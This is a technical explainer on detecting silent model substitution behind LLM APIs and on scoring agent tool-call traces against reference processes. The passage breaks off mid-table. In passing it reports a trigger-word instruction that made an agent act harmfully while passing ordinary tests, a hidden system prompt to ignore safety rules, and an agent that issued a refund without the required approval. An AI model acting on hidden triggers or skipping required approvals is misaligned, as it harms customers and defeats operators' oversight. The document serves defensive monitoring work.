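In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) hourly over more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

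Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked about some earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. The researchers counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level of variation, so the shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. Some may still be trivial, such as one at the provider Chutes that was probably a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

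Asking the model what it is does not help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama often changed even the family name it gave. Comparing responses word for word fails too. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 questions to several providers and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly.

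### Comparing two sets of responses

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the two-sample approach that most later work builds on. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the provider's interface, then tests whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights, to check whether the interface serves the stated model, or earlier responses from the same interface, to check whether it has changed since the evaluation.

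Let p be the reference's distribution of responses and q the interface's. The null hypothesis is p = q. Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD(p, q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference responses to the same prompt, z and z′ are two responses from the interface, E is an average, and k is a measure of similarity. The best k in their experiments counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. If p and q are equal, responses from different sources are on average as similar as responses from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

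Suppose the answer to a prompt is either "yes" or "no", and the reference returns "yes" 80% of the time but the interface only 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two interface answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and an interface answer with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

The test has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of 10 responses per prompt from each source.
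2. Estimate the MMD from these responses.
3. Shuffle the labels "reference" and "interface" at random many times, and recalculate the MMD after each shuffle.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. With 250 responses from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight, which makes them cheaper to run). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every swap to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

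In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the published Llama weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Cai and colleagues got weaker results with small models, where the power to detect 8-bit versions stayed below 20%.

### The rank-based uniformity test

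Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that requires only one response per prompt from the API (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*). The auditor can use ordinary user questions and never has to repeat one, so a dishonest provider is less likely to recognise the audit and answer it with the genuine model.

1. Send 100 prompts to the interface once each, and generate 100 responses per prompt with a local copy of the stated model.
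2. Score every response with the local copy. At each token, find the token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens, then average the logarithms of the ranks.
3. For each prompt i, calculate r_i, the share of local responses that score lower than the interface's response, and break ties at random.
4. Test whether the values of r_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the interface serves the stated model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones. A different model tends to choose tokens that the stated model considers unlikely, which pushes the values towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

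ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i)]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_(i) is the i-th smallest value. The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that value would lie if all n values were evenly spaced, so a large ω² is evidence against the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was 0.39 to 0.64 with the rank test and 0.21 to 0.63 with MMD. Neither test exceeded 0.16 for 8-bit versions. Average power was higher when the model had a hidden system prompt to ignore its safety rules (0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test, 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD). Each test used 100 requests, fewer than half as many as Gao and colleagues used, so the figures understate the power MMD can reach with more requests.

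The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. One provider left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. MMD flagged this endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. The rank test flagged it 19% of the time with the space still missing.

The rank test requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model such as Claude. MMD requires only text, but the auditor needs a trusted source of reference responses. Both tests work on batches of responses and cannot establish where a single response came from. *DiFR* (2025) instead verifies outputs using a random seed, which the provider must agree to share.

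### Log-probabilities and tool choices

Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, typically for 5 to 20 tokens. These logarithms contain far more information than the output token alone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used log-probabilities to find the 37 suspected changes. They send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the log-probabilities. A basic test repeats this ten times for each of two versions, averages the values for each token, and takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle the version labels to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The auditor needs log-probabilities recorded at an earlier date but doesn't need the model's weights.

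The method scored 0.915 on 290 slightly modified versions of five open-weight models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. MMD scored 0.670. The method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for MMD. The main obstacle is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. New hardware or software also changes the log-probabilities slightly, and the method can't distinguish this from a new model.

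Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the access problem by finding prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter the output. To find these prompts, they send random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those whose first output token varies. Their method needs only text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests.

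An agent's choice of tools can also help identify its model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a model several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and records which one it calls. It uses 20 such situations, with 50 requests for each and the tools in random order. The test compares how often the interface being tested and a trusted reference choose each tool, using MMD with a similarity of 1 for identical choices and 0 for different ones. It distinguished all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open-weight models. The reference can be the developer's own interface, so the test also works on closed models offered by a reseller.

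### When only some requests go to another model

A provider may send only a share of requests to a cheaper model. If λ is the share and r the substitute's distribution of responses, the auditor sees a mixture:

q = (1 − λ)p + λr

With λ = 0.1, about 20 of 200 responses come from the wrong model, and the auditor doesn't know which ones. Since q − p = λ(r − p), the MMD also shrinks with the square of the share, so replacing 10% of the responses produces a hundredth of the MMD that replacing all of them would. Cai and colleagues mixed responses from 8-bit versions of large Llama models into those of the original models. When 20% of the responses came from the 8-bit versions, MMD detected the mixture about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider.

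Tests based on tool choices have the same weakness. With 1,000 requests, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect that GPT-4o-mini was being substituted for GPT-4o once half the responses came from GPT-4o.

Detection is easier if the substitute sometimes gives a response that the stated model almost never gives. The number of requests needed then grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, whereas a test of small average differences may need a number proportional to 1/λ². Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for such responses by asking for random digits and strings, because each model has its own biases in what it produces as random. Their method also estimates the share:

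λ ≈ (f − a)/(b − a)

Here f is the proportion of the interface's responses that are telltale, and a and b are the same proportions for the stated model and the substitute. If f is 20%, a is 2% and b is 62%, the estimated share of responses coming from the substitute is (20 − 2)/(62 − 2), or 30%. At that share, the method detected substitution 85% of the time on average, counting only pairs of models that earlier measurements had shown to be distinguishable. It raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution.

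The same method also flagged as different 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same model. The researchers attribute these differences to quantization and to the software that runs the calculations, so a detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the models differ.

### Honest providers that differ from one another

Wang and colleagues compared the number of input tokens that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the number that the official chat template would produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt. To see how this affects the tests, they changed the system prompt of five small models in three ways, without changing the weights. Of the 15 comparisons, MMD wrongly reported a different model in 10, the rank test in 8 and the tool-choice test in 1. One error in 15 is too few to estimate the tool-choice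 test's error rate reliably, but it made far fewer errors than the other two.

These results are false alarms if the auditor only wants to know which weights the provider runs. But an operator checking the whole configuration would want to know about an unexpected system prompt.

An auditor can allow for legitimate differences by testing a composite null hypothesis, which says that the interface matches some member of a set of acceptable configurations rather than a single reference. The auditor rejects it only if none of them fits. Gao and colleagues used a simple version in their 2024 audit, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. This avoids accusing a provider that uses either precision, but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

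*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the set to between 16 and 19 configurations that vary in temperature, sampling cutoffs, repetition penalties, default system prompts and numerical precision. A legitimate setting tends to shift all responses together, while partial substitution adds a few outliers, and the method relies on this difference. It requires text from the interface and a local copy of the stated model.

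1. Calculate how surprising each response is to the stated model, compared with a response the model would typically produce itself: z = Σ(s_t − H_t)/√(Σσ_t²). The surprisal s_t is the negative log-probability of token t, and H_t and σ_t² are its expected value and variance.
2. Recalculate z at many temperatures, and choose the one that brings the sum of z over the whole batch closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
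3. Count the responses with z above 3.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, generate honest batches locally in every configuration in C, find the 95th percentile of the count for each, and take the largest.

The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, and no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests, the power for some of the substitutes was:

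| Stated model | Responses | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

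On the short responses, MMD and the rank test had no power against a 10% share of the main substitutes once the researchers had calibrated them to the same set of honest configurations. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the first 0.33 in the table to 0.62, but the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform remained undetected at a 10% share. The best of these tests can therefore miss a close relative of the stated model, and an older release is a plausible substitute.

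The false-alarm rates depend on which endpoints the researchers judged honest. They classified endpoints from the providers' documentation and a short test, so an endpoint that was secretly substituting could have counted as honest. The rates also depend on the choice of C. When the researchers removed the five configurations with repetition penalties, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9% on short responses. An operator checking that an evaluated configuration is still running can limit C to the variations it would accept without a new evaluation. Removing a configuration can lower the threshold but never raise it, so the narrower test is at least as sensitive.

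### Matching components and matching behaviour

A changed component may make no practical difference. Su and colleagues reworded a system prompt without changing its meaning and, separately, installed a minor software update. Both changes failed the hash check, but neither altered any of the agent's decisions on 120 tasks. The result is still compatible with up to about 2.5% of decisions changing, which could matter in a busy refund system, but it shows why they treat a mismatch as a reason for review rather than evidence of harm. Differences in text are also a rough guide to quality. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between two endpoints' scores on a programming test.

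A test of outputs can also miss a change that matters, because it covers only the prompts that the auditor sends. Su and colleagues prove that in any such test with N requests, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most Nδ, where δ is the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the output distributions of the original and changed configurations on the auditor's prompts. If δ is 0.001, 100 requests give an advantage of at most 10 percentage points, and if δ is zero, no number of requests is enough. They built such a case by adding to a system prompt an instruction that took effect only when a certain word appeared. The agent made the same decisions as before on every ordinary task but gave harmful outputs on 81% of the test inputs that contained the word. Comparing hashes of the system prompts exposed the change immediately.

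Even when every hash matches, an agent can behave differently from how it did in the evaluation, as the refund agent did when it gave in to the insistent customer.

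## How is one trace scored against a reference process?

A trace might show the unapproved refund that matching hashes could not. An analyst can score the trace against a reference process only if the trace consists of a few repeatable labels and the reference process is in a form that a program can run.

### From raw events to activities

Agent software logs much more than five steps per refund. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, sorts raw events into six types: a user's prompt, the start of an agent's work, the end of that work, a call to the model, a tool call, and a handover to another agent. When a customer in the study's example asks for an espresso, the log records the prompt, the start of the Order Agent's work, a model call with 372 input tokens and 27 output tokens, and a tool call with the order in its arguments. The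 format follows XES, a standard for event logs, so ordinary process mining software can read it. Every event in a conversation has the same case number, on the assumption that the conversation concerns a single request. If a customer asks for a refund and then places a new order, both end up in one trace.

To check the refund procedure, an analyst could keep only the tool calls and give each tool one of the five letters. Two search tools might both become L. The analyst also has to decide how to treat failed calls. If the payment system times out and the agent tries again, counting both calls as R makes a harmless retry look like a double payment.

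Some methods keep more detail. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) records tool calls with a hash of their argument schema (the structure of the arguments), along with document retrievals, refusals and escalations to a human. It discards free text and argument values, so an agent that calls the right tool with the wrong amount still counts as conforming.

### The reference process as a Petri net

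A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions connected by arrows. Transitions represent activities, and places hold tokens that record how far a run has got. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token. Firing removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. The marking is the arrangement of all the tokens at one moment.

The refund process needs six transitions:

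| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup (L) | start | found |
| Policy check (P) | found | checked |
| Approval (A) | checked | cleared |
| Skip (silent) | checked | cleared |
| Refund (R) | cleared | paid |
| Notify (N) | paid | end |

A silent transition fires without leaving an event in the log. In this net, it lets a refund proceed without approval. A run starts with one token in "start" and must finish with one token in "end", so the net allows exactly two sequences, L-P-A-R-N and L-P-R-N.

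A list of two sequences would work equally well here, but nets become more useful when steps run in parallel. A transition with several output places starts several branches, and one with several input places fires only after all of its incoming branches have finished. If an agent makes ten tool calls at once, they can finish in more than 3.6 million orders, which a small net can represent without listing them.

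### Token-based replay

The older way to score a trace is to play it through the net and count what goes wrong. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, describe the standard version, which has four counters: produced tokens (p), consumed tokens (c), missing tokens (m) and remaining tokens (r). If the next event in the trace matches a transition that can't fire, the algorithm adds the tokens it lacks and counts them as missing. Any tokens left over at the end count as remaining. The fitness of the trace is:

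f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, pays and notifies the customer without checking the policy. The replay of L-R-N has five steps:

1. Put a token in "start" (p = 1).
2. Fire L, which moves the token to "found" (c = 1, p = 2).
3. R needs a token in "cleared". The silent skip can't supply one, because "checked" is empty too. Add the missing token (m = 1) and fire R (c = 2, p = 3).
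4. Fire N, which puts a token in "end" (c = 3, p = 4).
5. Remove the token from "end" (c = 4). The token in "found" is still there (r = 1).

The fitness is ½(1 − 1/4) + ½(1 − 1/4) = 0.75. The leftover token is just before the policy check, which also helps locate the fault.

Added tokens can distort the rest of the replay. For example, an agent that pays both before and after the policy check produces the trace L-R-P-R-N. The first refund requires an added token, but the second uses the original one and looks normal. "Paid" now holds two tokens, which can't happen in a correct run. The fitness is 0.86, higher than for the agent that paid only once. If this agent also notifies the customer twice, the spare token allows the second N to fire, and the fitness rises to 0.88 even though the agent has made another mistake. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues call this build-up token flooding, and some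 versions of replay have rules to limit it.

The score also depends on how the net is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding a single silent transition can change the score. In the refund net, a silent step before Lookup would raise the fitness of L-R-N from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the net would still allow the same two sequences.

### Alignments

Most modern methods use alignments instead, matching the whole trace to one complete allowed sequence. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI with human values.) Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, define three kinds of move:

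- In a synchronous move, the trace and the process take the same step.
- In a log move, the trace contains an event that the process does not take.
- In a process move, the process takes a step that the trace lacks. (The literature says "model move", because it calls a reference process a process model.)

The best alignment for L-R-N needs one process move for the missing policy check. The symbol ≫ means "no move":

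| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | L | ≫ | ≫ | R | N |
| Reference process | L | P | skip | R | N |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alignment γ is a sequence of pairs. Ignoring the ≫ symbols, the first entries must form the trace and the second entries must form a complete run of the net. The standard cost function assigns 1 to each log move and each process move, and 0 to synchronous moves and silent steps. The cost of γ, written δ(γ), is the sum of its moves' costs. An optimal alignment γ* has the lowest possible cost.

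Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, give the usual conversion into a score:

fitness = 1 − δ(γ*) / δ_worst

The worst case, δ_worst, is an alignment in which nothing matches. Every event in the trace becomes a log move, and the process completes its shortest run by itself. For L-R-N, that means 3 log moves and 4 process moves (L, P, R and N), for a total of 7. The fitness is 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

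### Finding the cheapest alignment

The standard method treats finding the best alignment as a shortest-path problem. It turns the trace into a small net, a chain with one transition per event, and combines it with the reference process to form the synchronous product. Each state in the product pairs a position in the trace with a marking of the reference process, and each step between states is one of the three moves. This avoids trying every allowed sequence, which would be slow, and impossible for a process with loops because it allows infinitely many.

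For L-R-N, there are 4 positions and 6 markings, so the search has at most 24 states. The cheapest route is:

(0, start) → (1, found) → (1, checked) → (1, cleared) → (2, paid) → (3, end)

Only the step from "found" to "checked" adds a penalty. Practical tools usually search with the A* algorithm, which estimates the remaining penalty from each state to skip unpromising routes.

Several alignments can share the lowest cost. If the agent checks the policy before it looks up the order, the trace is P-L-R-N. In one optimal alignment, P is an extra event at the start and is missing later. In another, L is missing at the start and is an extra event later. Both have a cost of 2 and a fitness of 0.75, but the choice between them determines whether the policy check or the lookup is reported as the deviation.

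### Setting the costs

With the standard costs, skipping the policy check counts the same as forgetting to notify the customer, but an analyst can set different costs. *Federated Conformance Checking* (Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst, 2025) gives the example that skipping a payment may be more serious than sending too many letters. If a missing policy check costs 5 and everything else costs 1, the best alignment for L-R-N costs 5, the worst case costs 3 + 8 = 11, and the fitness drops from 0.86 to 0.55. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so a fitness score is hard to interpret without its cost function.

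Fitness also depends on the length of the process. If a process has 40 required steps and the agent skips one, the fitness is 1 − 1/79, or 0.99, even if the missing step was the only safety check. A threshold that catches a skipped step in a five-step refund would therefore miss one in a long coding task.

Averaging over a log further dilutes the effect of a skipped step. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual log fitness as the mean over all traces. If 50 of 1,000 refunds skip the policy check and the rest conform, the log fitness is 0.993. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) uses a cruder measure, the percentage of traces that conform completely, which would be 95%. For a step that the agent must never skip, the percentage is easier to act on than the mean, and the list of 50 traces is more useful than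 either.

### An unapproved refund with a perfect score

Suppose the agent pays $250 without the required approval, and its trace is L-P-R-N. Every event has a synchronous move, so the alignment cost is 0 and the fitness is 1. The agent broke the most important rule in the procedure, but the net allows L-P-R-N because that trace is correct for small orders and the net doesn't include amounts.

Using separate activity labels for large and small refunds partly solves this problem. The net can then require approval before every large refund. The trace of the $250 refund now lacks one step, so its fitness is 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. However, this requires a new label for every distinction that matters, and it becomes awkward if the limit varies by customer or country. Formal rules that can refer directly to the amount handle such cases better.

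### Precision

The other failure comes from the process rather than the trace. If a reference process allows the five activities in any order and any number of times, every trace has a fitness of 1, including R-R-R, in which the agent pays three times and does nothing else. Anyone who derives a reference process from traces could get perfect fitness this way, so process mining also measures precision.

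Carmona (2022), in a chapter of the *Process Mining Handbook*, defines precision as the share of the process's behaviour that occurs in the log. Counting sequences doesn't work if the process has a loop, because the process then allows infinitely many sequences and the share that occurs in any finite log is zero. A common solution is to take each opening sequence of activities in the log and compare the activities that came next with those the process allows next. An activity that the process allows at that point but that never occurs there in the log is called an escaping edge.

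Take a log with one L-P-A-R-N trace and one L-P-R-N trace:

| Trace so far | Times reached | Next activities in the log | Allowed by the refund process | Allowed by the process that permits everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 2 | L | 1 | 5 |
| L | 2 | P | 1 | 5 |
| L-P | 2 | A, R | 2 | 5 |
| L-P-A | 1 | R | 1 | 5 |
| L-P-A-R | 1 | N | 1 | 5 |
| L-P-R | 1 | N | 1 | 5 |

Multiplying each count by the number of times the log reached that point and adding up the rows gives totals of 11 for the log, 11 for the refund process and 45 for the permissive process. Precision is therefore 11/11 = 1 for the refund process and 11/45, or about 0.24, for the permissive process.

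Precision can also reveal a kind of drift that fitness misses. If the deployed agent starts asking for approval on every refund, all its traces are L-P-A-R-N. The fitness stays at 1, but the agent never goes straight from P to R any more, so the precision falls to 5/6, or 0.83. This signal is fragile, because a single L-P-R-N trace among a thousand would bring the precision back to 1.

In *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017) listed five properties that a precision score should have and found that no existing measure had them all. In one of their examples, two nets that allowed exactly the same sequences scored 0.33 and 0.52 on the same log, while a stricter net scored 0.44. In another, adding an allowed trace lowered precision from 0.75 to 0.71. Lee and colleagues also use a different formula, averaging the ratios at each step instead of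 dividing one total by another, which would give 0.90 for the agent that always seeks approval. Precision is therefore best for comparing two logs against the same net with the same formula.

There is some evidence that fitness and precision together are related to quality. Lee and colleagues had a language model divide solutions to mathematics problems into 20 kinds of activity, such as "apply theorem" or "check validity". They scored the solutions against those of a stronger model, using the harmonic mean of fitness and precision. For all four models tested, correct solutions scored higher on average than wrong ones. When they used the score as an extra reward in training, one training method's average on five benchmarks rose from 17.2 to 32.5, but another's fell from 22.3 to 20.8.

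### Simpler trajectory scores

Developers who test agents more often compare each run with one correct sequence of tool calls, called a gold trace, than with a Petri net. The simplest test, exact match, requires the same tools in the same order. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing framework for agents written in Java, also offers an in-order match, which requires the expected calls to appear in order but permits other calls in between. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other.

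The scores can disagree a good deal. Here the order is small, the gold trace is L-P-R-N, and each edit costs 1:

| Trace | Exact match | In-order match | Edit distance | Alignment fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-P-R-N | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| L-R-N (no policy check) | No | No | 1 | 0.86 |
| L-P-A-R-N (needless approval) | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| L-P-R-R-N (pays twice) | No | Yes | 1 | 0.89 |
| P-L-R-N (wrong order) | No | No | 2 | 0.75 |

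Exact match fails an agent for a harmless extra approval. In-order match allows extra steps, so it passes an agent that pays twice. *AgentTrustCI* addresses the second problem by first checking separate lists of tools that the agent must not call at all or must not call more than once.

The names of these scores are not standardised. In *GRAFT* (2026), exact match is a yes-or-no test of the whole sequence. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) uses a similar name for the share of the sequence that is identical before the first difference, so an early mistake lowers the score much more than a late one. *AuditKIT* (2026) reports a "precision" that is the share of the agent's calls that match a call in the reference. This measure is unrelated to escaping edges, and it gives the trace P-L-R-N a perfect 1 even though its steps are in the wrong order.

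Alignment cost is a form of edit distance. The main difference is that an alignment compares the trace with the nearest sequence the process allows, instead of with one fixed sequence. The standard alignment also has no replacement move, so if the agent issues store credit instead of a refund, the edit distance is 1 but the alignment cost is 2, one for the extra step and one for the missing step.

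*AuditKIT* closes part of the gap by letting a reference list several valid routes and scoring the run against the best match. *AgentLens* (2026) merges several runs of a coding task into one reference, but 65% of its score depends on the general shape of the run, such as whether the agent explores before it edits and tests afterwards. That is reasonable for coding, where many routes can lead to a good solution, but it would be a poor way to find one missing approval.

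An important advantage of gold traces is that they can include arguments. Elkoussy and Perez use a weighted edit distance as part of a training reward. An inserted, deleted or different tool adds 1 to the distance, and the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. The gold trace for a $250 order is L-P-A-R-N with a refund of $250. If the agent skips the approval and refunds $205 by mistake, the distance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, whereas the same trace aligns with the refund net without any deviation.

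However, a gold trace applies to only one input, and somebody has to know the right answer in advance. This is feasible for an evaluation's fixed tasks, but a deployed agent receives new orders every day, and nobody has written gold traces for them. The same reference process can score traces from both evaluation and deployment, which is the main reason to use one for measuring drift.

### Long traces and live events

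An alignment can take a lot of computation. Schwanen and van der Aalst worked out how the difficulty depends on the kind of net, using three standard classes. For problems in P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For NP-complete problems, a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder.

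| Reference process | Finding the cheapest alignment |
|---|---|
| Safe nets (never more than one token in a place) | PSPACE-complete |
| Safe, sound workflow nets (one start, one end, and every run can finish properly) | PSPACE-complete |
| Sound, free-choice workflow nets (transitions that share one input place share them all) | NP-complete |
| Process trees (nested blocks of sequence, choice, parallel steps and loops) | NP-complete |
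| Acyclic nets (no loops) | NP-complete |
| Process trees without parallel blocks, or in which each activity occurs only once | P |
| Nets with a fixed maximum number of tokens | P |

Parallel steps cause most of the difficulty. The refund net never holds more than one token, so it belongs in the last row. Even a trace with 10,000 events would give the search only about 60,000 states. If an agent hands work to ten subagents that each take five steps, the subagents' progress alone has 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million. Loops are not the main problem, since computing alignments remains NP-complete even for nets without them.

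The result for process trees suggests including the subagent's name in each event's label. If several subagents can call the same search tool, the label "search" occurs in several parallel branches, and the software has to match each event to a branch. Adding the name removes this ambiguity and may move the process into the easy class.

These results concern the worst case, and ordinary business logs are often much easier. *FoldA* (2025), a method for processes with parallel steps, took less than a second per trace on average for 10 of 13 real-life datasets, with a limit of 100 seconds per trace. A few traces may still have been very slow, and the datasets came from business processes rather than agents, so an operator would need to time the method on its own traces.

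For very long traces, *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (2024) divides the trace into pieces and aligns them one after another, using information about the whole trace to avoid choices that look good only locally. The method found an optimal alignment in most cases. When it doesn't, the reported fitness can be too low but never too high, because a valid alignment can't score better than the optimal one.

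Checking events as they arrive adds another difficulty, because the run isn't finished. The software computes a prefix-alignment, which matches the events so far to the beginning of an allowed sequence and doesn't penalise steps that may still come. *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking* (2021) describes a way to update the alignment after each event with little computation. If the process allows the new activity at the current marking, the software adds a synchronous move; otherwise, it runs a new search. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) describes a method that saves the results of the previous search and continues from there. Both methods have to keep data in memory for every open case.

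The diagnosis can change as more events arrive. Suppose the refund agent has done L and then R. It may have skipped the policy check, or it may have paid too early and still be about to do the check. Each explanation involves one deviation. If the next event is N, the first explanation requires fewer deviations, and if it is P, the second does. The software can report a deviation immediately, but it may need later events to identify which one occurred.

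### SAP's coffee-shop agents

Vu and colleagues tried conformance checking on a set of agents built for the purpose. Four agents ran an imaginary coffee shop. One took orders, one managed the stock, one made the drinks and one handled complaints and refunds. Eighteen practitioners, including consultants, enterprise architects and process managers, used the system for an hour and produced 371 traces.

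The comparison with the specification showed both omitted and inserted steps. The Order Agent did not calculate the total. The Barista Agent did not estimate the preparation time and then remade an item, which the specification did not include at that point. The researchers also compared runs for similar orders. The Barista Agent estimated the time before preparing the drink in 13 runs and did not in 4. All of these orders were completed, so a test of outcomes alone might have missed the difference.

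The practitioners then explored the results on dashboards. When asked which information was most valuable, 78% chose the view of the different paths that agents took, and 44% chose compliance. 83% reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency. These results are opinions given after a guided session, and eleven of the eighteen practitioners had little or no experience with AI. Nobody measured whether the dashboards helped people find faults faster or make better decisions.

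The study shows that standard process mining tools can identify specific missing or extra steps in agent traces. It does not estimate how often agents deviate in practice, because the researchers deliberately induced some of the failures, including hallucinations and loops. All four agents ran on GPT-4.1 in a single invented scenario, and a newer model might follow the procedure more closely. The researchers also did not compare an evaluated version of the agents with a later one, so the deviations they found show departures from a specification but are not evidence of drift.

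## How are two distributions of traces compared?

Suppose the refund agent sought approval in 60% of its evaluation runs but seeks it in only 20% of its deployed runs. The deployed log then contains 20% L-P-A-R-N and 80% L-P-R-N. Fitness and precision both stay at 1, even though 400 of every 1,000 refunds take a different route. The cause may be harmless, such as fewer large orders, but an operator has to detect the change before looking for its cause. The operator can detect it by comparing the logs as distributions, using the share of runs that follow each sequence.

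### Three distances

Let P(t) be the share of trace t in the evaluation log and Q(t) its share in the deployed log. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|

For the refund agent, this is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, meaning that 40% of the runs would have to follow a different sequence for the logs to match. The same number determines how accurately someone can guess which log a single trace came from. If someone picks one of the logs by tossing a coin and draws a random trace from it, the best guess is "evaluation" when the trace includes approval and "deployed" when it doesn't. That guess is right ½(1 + 0.4) = 70% of the time.

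The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/M(t)) + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂(Q(t)/M(t))

Here M is 40% L-P-A-R-N and 60% L-P-R-N. The two sums are 0.117 and 0.132, and the divergence is their average, about 0.125 bits. In the coin-toss game, one trace therefore provides on average an eighth of the information needed to identify which log it came from.

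The Jensen–Shannon distance, about 0.35 here, is the square root of the divergence. Both range from 0 to 1, and papers report either one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality. After three releases, therefore, the distance from the evaluated agent to the latest version can't exceed the sum of the distances between successive versions.

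The earth mover's distance treats the distributions as two piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. For traces, "how far" is usually the edit distance divided by the length of the longer trace, so deleting one step from a five-step trace is a distance of 0.2. Turning the evaluation log into the deployed log means deleting the approval from 40% of the traces, so the distance between the logs is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which means that on average 8% of a trace has to change.

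The three measures can rank the same changes quite differently:

| Change from the evaluated refund agent | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
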